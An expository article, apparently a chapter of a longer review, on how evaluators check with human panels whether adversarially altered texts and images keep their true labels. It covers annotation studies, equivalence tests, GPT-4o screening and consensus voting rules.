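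The transfer filter may have increased the share of invalid examples. If an attack turns a negative review into a positive one, any good classifier will change its output, so the example will pass the filter. Genuine mistakes are more likely to affect only one classifier. A similar effect put many mislabelled photographs in the hard ImageNet test sets. But the limit on changed words probably removed some of the worst rewrites, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

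The filtering would also have rejected some examples without an attack. Wang and colleagues tested their qualified annotators on 100 unaltered examples from each task, and the majority vote matched the dataset's label for 95 in SST-2 but only 85 in MNLI. The final filter would therefore have removed about 15% of unaltered MNLI examples, and the requirement for four votes would probably have removed more.

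Rejection rates varied widely by type of attack. On SST-2, annotators rejected 22% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which mostly introduces typing errors, and 63% of those from TextFooler. For about two thirds of the rejected TextFooler examples, the annotators didn't agree enough on a label, and they gave the rest a new label. Readers can usually recognize a misspelled word, but they can't recover the original when an attack has replaced it with a different word.

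Passing all four filters doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In one pair of questions in the benchmark, the first asked whether the writer could learn mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26 and the second asked about 24, so the two were not duplicates. An attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?" The benchmark still labels the pair "not equivalent", but the classifier's answer, "equivalent", looks right.

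### Why the human studies give different numbers

*TCAB*, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark, contains 1.5 million successful examples from twelve attacks on sentiment and abuse classifiers. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had people label 5,581 of these examples and found that 67.6% kept their original label. The share ranged from 61.1% to 73.9% across individual attacks.

The table compares this study with the other two that measured label preservation directly.

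| Study | Changed texts | How people gave a label | Original label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Reviews of up to 50 words | Choice of positive or negative | 71.86% (unaltered texts: 88.78%) |
| Asthana and colleagues, sentiment | Tweets and film reviews | Median of five ratings from 1 to 5 | 48.3–52.4% |
| Asthana and colleagues, abuse | Toxic comments | Median of five ratings from 1 to 5 | 80.7–81.3% |
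| Mozes and colleagues, programs | IMDB reviews | Mean of about 3.5 ratings from 1 to 5 | 82–93% |
| Mozes and colleagues, people | IMDB reviews | Mean of about 3.5 ratings from 1 to 5 | 58% |

The studies treat unclear texts differently. Asthana and colleagues count a positive or negative label as kept only if the median rating is on the correct side of 3, so a text that now seems neutral counts as a failure. Dyrmishi and colleagues offered only two choices, so a rater guessing at random would still pick the original label half the time. Mozes and colleagues left out texts with a mean rating of exactly 3.

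Suppose that 100 changed reviews include 50 that clearly keep their sentiment, 10 that clearly reverse it and 40 that readers can't decide about. The share scored as keeping their sentiment is 50% if undecided cases count as failures, about 70% if readers have to guess, and 83% if the evaluator drops the undecided cases. These invented results are close to the published ones, but the scoring rule can't explain the whole difference between the published results. Mozes and colleagues dropped only 80 of the nearly 1,200 texts in their study, because the mean of several uncertain ratings is rarely exactly 3.

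The source of the replacement words matters too. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, examples from BAE and CLARE kept their original label least often, only 55.4% of the time. Both attacks use a language model to suggest words that fit a gap in the sentence. "Terrible" fits the gap in "The film was ___" as well as "wonderful" does, and Wang and colleagues note that BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms when it fills such gaps. TextFooler, which chooses words using embeddings designed to place antonyms far apart, was one of four attacks whose examples people labelled almost as accurately as unaltered texts.

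BAE did much better in the study by Mozes and colleagues, where 82% of its successful examples kept their sentiment. The reviews were probably much longer, since IMDB reviews average 231 words, and BAE changed only about 4% of the words, which left plenty of other clues to the sentiment. But length doesn't always help. Asthana and colleagues found that reworded IMDB reviews kept their labels only 52.4% of the time, hardly more often than the short texts in SST-2.

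Some of the failures in that study may have come from the annotators. The main results don't include ratings of unaltered texts, so we can't tell how often the same workers would have disagreed with the dataset's labels anyway. The narrow range across the twelve attacks, 61.1% to 73.9%, is also suspicious. Some of the attacks only misspell words, such as changing "amateurish" to "amateirish", while another changed it to "enthusiastic", so we would expect a wider range. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a range of 55.4% to 87.5%, even though all their attacks replaced whole words.

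A simpler explanation for the high figure for abuse is that Asthana and colleagues attacked only comments that were originally toxic, and a comment with three insults is still toxic after one is removed. With only toxic comments, an annotator who carelessly labelled everything toxic would also make it appear that every label was preserved. Including some harmless comments would expose this.

### People who reword texts by hand

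In the MNIST study, a person with an image editor was better than a program at changing an image's correct label. Mozes and colleagues instead asked people to fool a sentiment classifier without changing the text's sentiment.

The researchers recruited 43 workers. After practice tasks, each worker edited four IMDB reviews by replacing individual words, without adding or deleting any. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its new output after every attempt. Workers had to make at least 15 attempts per review. The study collected 170 usable reviews.

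The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the reviews, compared with 86% in a practice task that didn't ask them to preserve meaning and grammar. A separate group of raters found that only 58% of the workers' successful changes kept the original sentiment. For the four attack programs, the figure was 82–93%.

The workers may still have followed their instructions. The classifier was 93.8% accurate on unaltered reviews, so one of the easiest ways to change its output was to change the sentiment. The study used the first edit that changed the output, and that edit had often changed the sentiment too. Programs can keep searching for a word that fools the classifier without changing the sentiment. People needed about 11 queries for a successful, sentiment-preserving change, compared with nearly 300 for BAE and about 141,000 for the slowest program.

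The unsuccessful edits support this explanation, since 90% of them kept their sentiment. The programs showed the same pattern with a smaller gap. For BAE, 97% of unsuccessful changes and 82% of successful ones kept their sentiment. An evaluator who checks a random sample of all changed texts will therefore overestimate how many of the successful ones are valid, so the sample should come from the successful ones.

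A language model may also change the label when it rewords a text, even if the prompt tells it to preserve the sentiment. The workers had the same instruction, and 42% of their successful changes failed to follow it. If the evaluator keeps requesting new versions until one fools the classifier, the versions kept will be those most likely to have changed the label.

### How far automatic checks can replace people

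All the attacks in these human studies date from 2021 or earlier, and none uses a modern chat model. The label-preservation rates from these studies may not apply to fluent rewrites of whole sentences. Wang and colleagues included some older programs that rewrite sentences, but their table of filter results covers only the attacks that change individual words.

Whole-sentence rewriting also makes some of the checks useless. A word-level threshold compares each new word with its match in the original, but some words in a good paraphrase may have no match. A 15% limit on changed words would reject nearly every paraphrase, including the best ones.

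Sentence similarity still works in principle. Morris and colleagues report that two common sentence encoders had correlations of 0.782 and 0.865 with human scores on a standard similarity test, where 1 would be perfect. But that test measures similarity, not whether the label has changed. It also gives little information about close cases. An encoder can score well by separating unrelated sentences from near-copies, while a reworded text and its original are almost always near the top of the scale. The threshold of 0.98 applies to only one encoder, so an evaluator who uses another has to repeat the human ratings.

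Grammar checkers are even less helpful. A text's grammar is weak evidence about its label, and the checkers can also disagree with people about errors. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the changed texts, while participants said that the attacks had introduced errors in 40.6%. As the attacks changed more words, LanguageTool found more errors and participants reported fewer.

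A more direct check is to have another classifier label the changed text, but that classifier may have the same weakness as the first. The AdvGLUE filters provide rough evidence of this problem. Every example that reached the annotators had fooled all three classifiers, so a vote among those classifiers would have rejected the original label every time. People still clearly supported the original label for 29–47% of these examples, depending on the task, so the vote would have thrown out the mistakes that the benchmark was looking for.

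Those models were relatively small, and a current language model would probably do better. Its error rate on attacked texts still has to be measured against human judgments, because good performance on ordinary reviews doesn't show that it can handle reviews chosen to confuse a classifier.

Automatic checks are a useful way to reduce human work if the evaluator also measures what they remove. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 successful examples and a similarity filter keeps 200. People could label 100 of the kept examples and 100 of the 800 rejected ones, mixed with some unaltered texts, without seeing the original labels. If half of the rejected sample is valid, the filter has discarded about 400 real classifier mistakes.

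## Checking whether an edited image keeps its label

Attackers can apply semantic perturbations to images too, such as repainting a car, laying a coloured grid over a photograph or having a program redraw the whole scene. These edits can change pixel values by far more than 8/255, so the evaluator can't use a pixel limit to decide whether the label still holds.

### What each kind of edit can do to the class

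The simplest edits change only the colours. SemanticAdv, an attack from 2018, shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture and leaves the brightness alone. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that such shifts can push a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 10%. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes depends on colour, so a frog that has been turned blue keeps its label. In ImageNet, a colour change can make the label doubtful. Fazlija and colleagues print a photograph labelled "green lizard" that one attack coloured an unrealistic red. The species is the same, but someone choosing among ImageNet's many lizards might well pick another one.

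Other edits change an attribute of the object or scene. In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) used StyleGAN, a network that generates a picture from two sets of numbers. For a bedroom, the style variables control the camera angle, furniture and colours, while the noise variables control fine detail. The attack adjusts these numbers step by step until the classifier's output changes, with no limit on how much the pixels change. A bedroom with different furniture is still a bedroom, but they also attacked a classifier that sorts faces into male and female. They note that some men lost their beards and some women's faces became more masculine, which are changes to the features people use to decide on the label. Many of the faces also came from the generator, so there is no real person whose sex could settle the correct label.

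Masks cover part of an image with a pattern. They rarely add anything that looks like another class, so they are more likely to make the image ambiguous than to change its label.

Diffusion models, which make images by gradually removing random noise, can redraw an entire photograph and replace the object with no visible sign of the edit. An image generated from scratch has no original label. Poursaeed and colleagues describe an earlier method by Song and colleagues, which searches a generator's output for images that fool the target classifier while a second classifier still assigns the intended class. The label is then the class requested from the generator, and people still have to confirm it because only the second classifier has checked it.

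### Three conditions for a successful edit

Fazlija and colleagues define success for edits that no pixel limit covers. The starting image *x* must have exactly one correct label, which the classifier *f* gets right. The edited version *x′* is then an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. People choose the same label most often for *x′* as for *x*.
2. The classifier's output on *x′* differs from that label.
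3. People's average rating of how modified *x′* looks is within a tolerance Δ of the average for unaltered images.

In symbols, *P*(*y*|*x*) is the share of people who give image *x* the label *y*, *R* is a person's rating and E is the average:

argmax *P*(*y*|*x′*) = argmax *P*(*y*|*x*);

*f*(*x′*) ≠ argmax *P*(*y*|*x′*);

|E[*R*(*x′*)] − E[*R*(*x*)]| ≤ Δ.

The first two conditions are in effect the rule from Suggala and colleagues, with a panel of people as the base classifier. The third condition is new and compares the edited image with the collection it came from, rather than with an ideal photograph. Many ImageNet images are old, badly lit and low-resolution, so an edited image that looks equally poor can meet this condition.

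The first condition is weak because it considers only the leading label. Suppose 95% of people call the original photograph a green lizard. After the edit, 40% still do, 35% call it an agama (another ImageNet lizard), and the other 25% are spread across the remaining classes. The edit meets the first condition because "green lizard" is still the most common label. If the classifier outputs "agama", the edit also meets the second condition, and the evaluator records an error. But the example is ambiguous rather than valid, because most people no longer choose the original label. A panel of ten would put "green lizard" ahead of "agama" only about half the time, so even the leading label is unreliable here.

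Like the earlier definitions that use *c* or *g*, this one doesn't account for people who can't name any class. An evaluator should therefore offer a "can't tell" option and choose a consensus rule that sets the minimum share of all votes the leading label needs.

### How SCOOTER measures visible edits

Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks against the third condition. They started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs, about three per class. Each showed a single ImageNet object according to the ReaL labels and had no watermark, filter or other sign of editing. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against small pixel changes, which forced them to make larger edits.

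The researchers recruited people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and accepted only those who reported fluent English and normal colour vision. Candidates then had to answer correctly on five colour-vision images, some of which contained a digit, and then pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Of the 128 people invited for the first attack, 17 failed the colour test and 16 failed the picture-pair test. Many of the 17 had never chosen "I don't see a digit", so carelessness probably explains some of the failures.

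Each participant who passed rated 106 images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were unaltered, 50 had been edited by one attack, and six were attention checks. Three of the checks were badly corrupted pictures, and the other three contained instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more checks. They drew the images at random, so a participant might not see both versions of the same photograph. The 346 people who completed the study gave 17,300 ratings of edited images and as many of unaltered ones.

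Fazlija and colleagues analysed these ratings with an equivalence test called TOST, short for two one-sided tests. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because it may find no difference between edited and unaltered images only because the sample was too small. TOST starts from the assumption that the ratings do differ, by more than 0.2 points. One test is used to rule out that unaltered images score more than 0.2 points higher than edited ones, and the other to rule out that they score more than 0.2 points lower. An attack passes only if both possibilities are ruled out.

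The tolerance of 0.2 comes from a simulation. For each of the first three attacks, the simulation drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated the average rating each group gave to unaltered images. In the most variable case, this average ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, about 0.2 on either side of the overall mean. The tolerance therefore reflects how much the score depends on who takes part, not how visible an edit can be before it stops being useful to an attacker.

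| Attack | Method | Classifier fooled | Mean rating, edited | Mean rating, unaltered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts all colours | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours regions with colours found in real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
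| AdvPP | Diffusion model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion model | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the equivalence test. Failing the test only means that equivalence wasn't shown, but even the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance, so participants could clearly see the edits. A seventh attack, designed to fool classifiers it had no access to, also failed the test, with a gap of 1.01. It fooled the target classifier on only 3.6% of the photographs.

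The participants were looking for edits, though. The study's title on Prolific was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", half of the ordinary images were edited, and a leaderboard listed the best scores. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice less. The test also averages over all of an attack's images, while the definition applies to each image separately, so some of AdvPP's pictures may well have passed for real photographs even though the attack as a whole failed the test.

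### GPT-4o as a first screen

A study of one attack costs about £215, or $293. Fazlija and colleagues therefore also gave the instructions and the same scale to GPT-4o, OpenAI's image-reading model from 2024. Having it rate an edited version of each of the 2,966 photographs would cost about $5.

GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the unaltered images and negative ratings to between 89% and 95% of the images from four of the attacks. It did much worse on the other two, giving negative ratings to 61.4% of ACA's images and only 29.5% of AdvPP's. Its mean rating for AdvPP was +0.50, while people's was −0.52. An evaluator can therefore use low GPT-4o ratings as a cheap way to reject an attack as too visible, but a high rating isn't evidence that people would miss the edits. A newer model would need its own comparison with human ratings.

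Standard image-quality measures were a worse guide. In a combined ranking from eight of them, Natural Color Fool came first, even though people found its edits the most obvious.

### What the ratings leave open about the label

SCOOTER measures whether people can see that an image was edited. Its participants never said what an edited image showed, so the study didn't test the first condition. Checking the second condition would also require participants' votes on what each image shows. The success rates in the table rest on the assumption that each edited image keeps its original label.

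The ratings can't replace those votes. If an attack replaced a cat with a flawless picture of a dog, participants who had never seen the cat would rate the picture as real, so the edit would fully meet the third condition despite changing the label. This is a concern for ACA because Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new images that "only vaguely resemble" the originals, usually with the main object drawn in an abstract way.

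The researchers also ran four classifiers that the attacks had not targeted, which provides some indirect evidence. On Natural Color Fool's images, three of them still gave a correct label for the original photograph 85–92% of the time, and the fourth did so 66% of the time. On ACA's images, the four did so only 27–36% of the time. If an independent classifier still outputs the original class, the object is probably still recognisable, but if it doesn't, the classifier may be wrong or the object may be gone. So Natural Color Fool, which made the most obvious edits, probably preserved most of its labels, while ACA's labels remain in doubt. An evaluator could learn much more by collecting a few hundred votes on ACA's images.

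### Two studies that asked for the label

Poursaeed and colleagues had three Mechanical Turk workers label each of 4,800 edited images from twelve classes of LSUN, a dataset of scenes and objects. The majority vote matched the original label for 99.2% of the images. The figure was 99.7% when the attack changed the noise variables and 98.7% when it changed the style variables. Changing the style variables sometimes made a picture unrecognisable.

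Three votes are too few to establish whether a single image kept its label, but they can give a good estimate for a large set of images. If 60% of people would choose the original label, at least two of three workers will choose it about 65% of the time, so a fairly ambiguous image will usually pass. Such an image would still fail about 35% of the time, and only 0.8% of the 4,800 images failed, so at most about 2.3% of them could have been that ambiguous.

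The high figure probably doesn't apply to the attacks in the SCOOTER study. Poursaeed and colleagues used classifiers with no adversarial training, and their attack stopped as soon as it fooled the classifier, on average after four to nine small steps. The classes were also easy to tell apart, and they report no such vote for the edited faces, where the edits were most likely to change the label.

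hCaptcha, which checks whether a website's visitors are human, lays patterns over pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues tested masks modelled on these patterns. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each of four opacity levels, from no mask to about half opaque. They chose among ten very different ImageNet classes, with no time limit, and their average accuracy was above 93% at every level.

If each person labelled 25 pictures per level, at most ten of the 150 answers were wrong. These could be ten separate slips or, if everyone saw the same pictures, one picture that nobody recognised plus a few slips. The average would be the same in both cases, but the second would include an invalid example. The number of pictures is a bigger limitation than the number of people, because even if all 25 pictures had kept their labels, up to 11% of all masked pictures could still be invalid.

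The panel is large enough to show that people classify masked pictures much more accurately than an ordinary ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell sharply even under the faintest mask. It is much weaker evidence about the best networks, which misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right under the heaviest mask. People may have got up to 7% wrong at that level, and a few more unreadable pictures would change the comparison. Zimmerli and colleagues also used masks to compare 36 networks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the panel chose among ten distinct classes, so its results can't show that people can still identify a masked terrier's breed.

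### When an edit has to be invisible

The third condition can decide the whole result. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier on 92.2% of the photographs, or about 2,735 images. An evaluator who applies the equivalence test to the attack as a whole would count none of these errors, while one who requires only a clear label would probably count most of them.

The reason for requiring edits to be imperceptible is partly historical. When edits were tiny pixel changes, imperceptibility also ensured that the label stayed the same, because people who can't tell two images apart side by side must see the same object in both. That reasoning fails when participants see the edited image without the original, as in the example of the imaginary cat and dog. Evaluators then have to justify requiring imperceptibility by what the attacker needs.

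Some attackers do need their edits to go unnoticed. Suppose a fraudster submits an altered photograph to an insurer, where a clerk looks at each picture before a classifier assesses the damage. If the clerk notices the editing, the attack fails whatever the classifier's output. The evaluator should therefore test whether a clerk at work would become suspicious, by showing people a realistic mix of pictures, most of them unaltered. SCOOTER's participants were alert to editing, so their judgments would give a cautious estimate of how often edits go unnoticed.

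Many attackers don't need to hide their edits. Zimmerli and colleagues mention people who alter harmful images to get them past automatic moderation. The audience has to recognise the content, but it won't mind a strange tint or a grid across the picture. A website that puts a mask over the pictures it uses to test visitors isn't hiding the edit from them either. The bird-or-bicycle contest likewise judged images by whether their class was certain, not by whether they had been edited.

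As with reworded texts, people can suspect that a picture is fake and still recognize what it shows. In a second experiment by Poursaeed and colleagues, workers judged whether pictures were real or generated. They called 25.3% of the unattacked generated pictures fake, compared with 25.7% of the noise edits and 29.2% of the style edits. Yet almost every edited picture had kept its label in the first experiment.

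It therefore seems best to require a clear label for every attack, and to require imperceptibility only when a person could stop the attack by noticing it. Asking participants both what the object is and whether the image was edited takes little extra work, provided that they name the object before being asked about editing. The evaluator can then report how many successful attacks kept their labels and how many of those also went unnoticed.

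### Deciding by a written requirement

Sometimes there is no attacker, and the evaluator wants to know whether a system will cope with ordinary variation. The edit then has to be realistic, but it can be noticeable, such as turning a car green. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tests such systems against written requirements. One requirement is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. An edit is legitimate if the "if" condition still holds afterwards.

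So that a requirement still applies after an edit, experts list features that they believe are irrelevant to it, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and an image-editing model changes one of them at a time. The experts have to choose carefully, because a requirement about not passing a stopped school bus would no longer apply if the edit turned the bus into an ordinary car. They also have to trust that the requirement is complete. A rule to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is ahead would still apply if the edit added a pedestrian to the road, but accelerating would be wrong.

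Mozumder and colleagues tested models for a simulated car, an experimental rover and pictures from Mars. They usually made 1,000 edited images for each feature and checked them with classifiers or, for Mars, a model that answers questions about pictures. By these checks, the condition still held for 93.4% of the images on average. The models failed 16.3% of the tests across the study. The driving model failed 39.7% of the time when the vehicle ahead was changed to green.

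No panel confirmed the labels. The lowest figure, 71.4%, was for edits to the number of trees under the green-light rule. Mozumder and colleagues looked at samples from the groups with the lowest figures and concluded that the classifiers were too strict. But they also mention that the green light isn't always clearly visible in the starting image. When it isn't, people couldn't confirm the condition from the picture either.

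Invalid images matter more when the failure rate is low. When the editing model changed the whole background under the green-light rule, the driving model failed 63.7% of the tests, and the check rejected 15.7% of the images. Even if every rejected image was among the failures, 48% of the tests would still show a real mistake. For lighting changes under the same rule, the failure rate was 19.2%. The check rejected 19.5% of edits to natural surroundings in general, so if it rejected lighting edits as often, invalid images could explain all of those failures. With 1,000 tests, those failures amount to about 192 images, few enough for people to inspect them all.

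## Turning votes into a verdict on each example

The evaluator must turn a handful of people's votes on each changed input into one of three verdicts: valid, label-changed or ambiguous. The same picture can get different votes depending on who looks at it, for how long, and which answers they can choose from, so the evaluator should settle these points before collecting votes.

### Who judges, and what they see

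For everyday classes such as cats and trucks, people in general are the authority, so it's best to ask many people and have each judge a small part of the set. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,008 generated images in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Sixty people each judged 168 images, and every image received ten votes.

The researchers recruited 64 people and excluded four based on a combination of warning signs: answers in under a second, mistakes on five obvious photographs, different answers when an image was repeated, and long runs of the same answer. They tuned this procedure in a pilot and did not change it afterward. An evaluator who decides whom to exclude after seeing the votes can easily end up removing the people who disagree. Inconsistent answers are only weak evidence of carelessness, because a careful person may well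 call an ambiguous image a frog the first time and a bird the second.

If the label depends on a written rule, a smaller, trained group makes more sense. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter that rejects descriptions of injuries. Over 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them produced more than 95% of the labels. The researchers checked each labeller on ten passages with known answers. In a small group, one busy labeller's misreading of the rule can affect thousands of labels, and a second vote helps only if it comes from someone who doesn't share the misreading.

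Each judge should see only one version of an input, either the original or the changed one. Someone who has just seen a photo of a horse knows what the brown smear in the changed version used to be, but the true label depends only on what the changed image shows. The evaluator can split the panel so that half the judges see one version and half see the other.

Side-by-side comparison can also be too sensitive. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of a photograph of something other than a cat and asked which looked more like a cat. One version had a change that pushed neural networks towards "cat", and the other had the mirror image of that change. With unlimited time and changes of 2/255 to 16/255, people picked the first version slightly but reliably more often than chance.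 None of them would have called the photograph a cat if asked what it showed. An evaluator who wants a label should therefore show one input at a time and ask what it is.

### How long people look

The best-known evidence that attacks on neural networks can also fool people comes from an experiment with very short viewing times. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog or spider and snake. People made more mistakes when an attack had changed the photograph by 32/255 than when the researchers had added the same change upside down. They often mistook one altered spider for a snake.

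Elsayed and colleagues showed images only briefly so that people would make mistakes even on unaltered photographs and small effects would become measurable. An evaluator wants to avoid such mistakes, because a panel working at that speed would report label changes in pictures that anyone could identify with more time. Elsayed and colleagues treat the labels of their altered images as unchanged, because people without a time limit generally still saw the original class.

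Unlimited time doesn't remove the effect completely. In an untimed version of the cat-and-dog task, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the images with the upside-down change. They suggest that changes of this size may cover up details that people need. So an evaluator can't assume that a visible change of 32/255 always preserves the label, even when viewers have unlimited time.

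If the considered answer of unhurried people defines the true label, then no attack can fool unhurried people as a group. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and write that anyone who wants to study such attacks will need a better standard than people's visual judgement. An evaluator of classifiers can still use this definition, provided that it specifies the viewing conditions as well as whose judgement counts. Drivers may see a road sign for only half a second, which doesn't change what the sign shows but is a reason to ask separately whether drivers would also misread it.

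Letting people take their time doesn't make sessions very long. The untimed sessions that Reznik and colleagues ran took about 20 minutes for just over 200 images, or roughly six seconds per image.

### Which answers people may choose

Zhou and Firestone (2019) reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people often agree with a neural network about images that look like nonsense. The experiments used 48 generated patterns that the network confidently classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel. Given the network's label and a random one, people chose the network's 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance. The figure was 90% when the question was simply "What is this?"

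Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses at random will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing, along with half of those who had exactly one match. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. On average, participants chose the network's label for only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of the images or more.

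Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 88% and 90% show that the agreement isn't due to chance alone. An evaluator who needs a label for each image should use the votes on that image, and most of the votes went against the network.

The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the patterns and offered people four labels for each. When the three alternatives came at random from the list of 48, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared some visible feature with the pattern, this fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For instance, the network called a glowing orange curve a volcano, which is an easy choice if none of the other options resemble the curve, but much harder if they include a lighter, a missile and a table lamp.

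In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone used altered handwritten digits and didn't let people give the original digit as an answer, because they were testing whether people could guess the network's mistake. According to the reanalysis, people did so 16% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. An evaluator who copied this design would conclude that every digit had changed its label, because nobody could choose the original one.

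Elsayed and colleagues show that a forced choice can mislead. In one condition, both available answers were wrong, so a participant might have to decide whether an aeroplane was a cat or a dog. Participants picked the attack's target class more often than chance. If the evaluator records only their choices, this looks like weak support for a new label.

With ten classes, the simplest solution is to show all ten, but with 1,000, the list should include the original label, the classifier's output and several lookalikes of each, in random order. The list also needs both a "can't tell" and a "something else" answer. If enough people choose either, the verdict is ambiguous, because the panel has given no class from the list. The two answers are still worth recording separately, because extra votes can't produce a label for an image that fits none of the classes, such as a clear picture of a zebra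 in CIFAR-10.

Asking people how sure they are adds useful information. Reznik and colleagues had people mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the others who saw the same image about 86% of the time, and about 93% of the time when that person was certain. But the question had two options and no "neither", and some of the images were hard to describe. If the only options are "lion" and "container ship", people will call a tawny blur a lion. The 86% therefore shows that people lean the same way, which they can do even when the picture doesn't clearly show the object.

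### How many votes, and how many must agree

Let *p* be the share of all suitable people who would give an example its original label. If the evaluator picks *n* of them at random and requires at least *k* votes for that label, the chance that the example passes is

P(pass) = the sum, for *j* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *j*) · *p*<sup>*j*</sup> · (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. For *p* = 0.8, all three of three people agree with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. At least four of five agree with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.737. The table gives the chance of passing under several consensus rules.

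| Share who see the original label | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 10 | 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 86% | over 99% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% | 94% | 74% | 88% | 91% |
| 60% | 65% | 22% | 68% | 34% | 38% | 25% |

A strict rule with few votes rejects many fairly clear examples. AdvGLUE's four-of-five rule rejects about a quarter of the examples for which 80% of people would choose the original label. Almost all of these are labeled ambiguous, since the chance that four of the five annotators agree on a different label is below 1%. A large ambiguous group may therefore be partly due to having few annotators per example.

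Lenient rules, by contrast, let most of the doubtful examples in the 60% row pass. No rule for three or five people works well on both that row and the 80% row. The last two columns both require 70% agreement. Doubling the panel from ten to 20 keeps slightly more of the fairly clear examples and fewer of the doubtful ones. Even ten votes give only a rough estimate for a single example, because seven out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

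The table assumes that *p* is known for each example, but evaluators usually know only an average. If people give the original label 80% of the time across 100 examples, every example might have *p* = 0.8, and a three-of-three rule would keep about 51. Or everyone might give the original label to 80 of the examples and no one might give it to the other 20, in which case the same rule would keep 80. Evaluators therefore can't work out how many examples are valid from average agreement alone.

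One way to save money is to collect two votes and ask a third person only when the first two disagree, as Ziegler and colleagues did for their test data. The result is the same as taking the majority of three, and when *p* is 0.8 it needs only 2.32 votes per example on average. However, this method never identifies an example as ambiguous, because with two possible answers the third vote always produces a majority. To find ambiguous examples and keep the saving, an evaluator can send split examples to a larger panel instead, though this will still miss some doubtful examples because the first two people happened to agree.

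How strict the voting rule should be depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator who wants to show that a classifier makes real mistakes can reasonably count only examples that nearly everyone labels the same way. But someone who claims that a classifier is safe shouldn't use a strict rule to discard its failures. Publishing the raw votes lets readers apply their own rule.

### Sending unchanged inputs through the same panel

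A panel will reject some unaltered inputs, as happened with the reviews in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The evaluator needs to measure this baseline rejection rate with the same panel, question and consensus rule used on the altered inputs, because each affects the rate. Mixing in unaltered inputs also stops the judges from assuming that everything they see has been attacked.

Using the baseline to filter out inputs whose unaltered version the panel rejected, then blaming the attack for any later rejection, still overstates the damage. Take inputs on which 80% of people see the original label. Under a four-of-five rule, 74% of them pass the first time. If a second panel then sees the same unaltered inputs, 26% of those that passed will fail. The evaluator can measure this effect by sending some unaltered inputs through twice, with different people each time.

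The unaltered inputs should also be of the same kind as the attacked ones. Ziegler and colleagues report that their first two labellers disagreed on 0.391% of ordinary passages and 10.2% of adversarial ones. Some of that difference must come from the rewriting, which pushed passages towards the border of the definition. But only 2.4% of the ordinary passages described an injury, and two people will rarely disagree about a passage where nobody gets hurt. The attackers' original passages, which did describe injuries, would have made a fairer comparison.

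For images, the upside-down changes are a useful second control. They damage the picture about as much as the real attack but don't push it towards the other class, so they help distinguish a loss of quality from a change of label.

### When a written policy sets the label

A harmful-text filter has to enforce a policy, so the policy decides what counts as harm, even when the majority has a different idea of it. The filter that Ziegler and colleagues tested works with a program that continues stories. It reads three sentences and a proposed fourth. Under the policy, it has to reject the fourth if the most natural reading adds a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than expected. The injury must be at least as bad as a bruise or cut, and illness and death count too.

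This fairly precise definition still leaves hard cases. In one passage, a man says he will send a text message about the weather if he wounds his enemy. In the fourth sentence, a message arrives predicting snow. The filter accepted it. The sentence itself doesn't describe an injury, but a reader who remembers the code will conclude that someone has been wounded.

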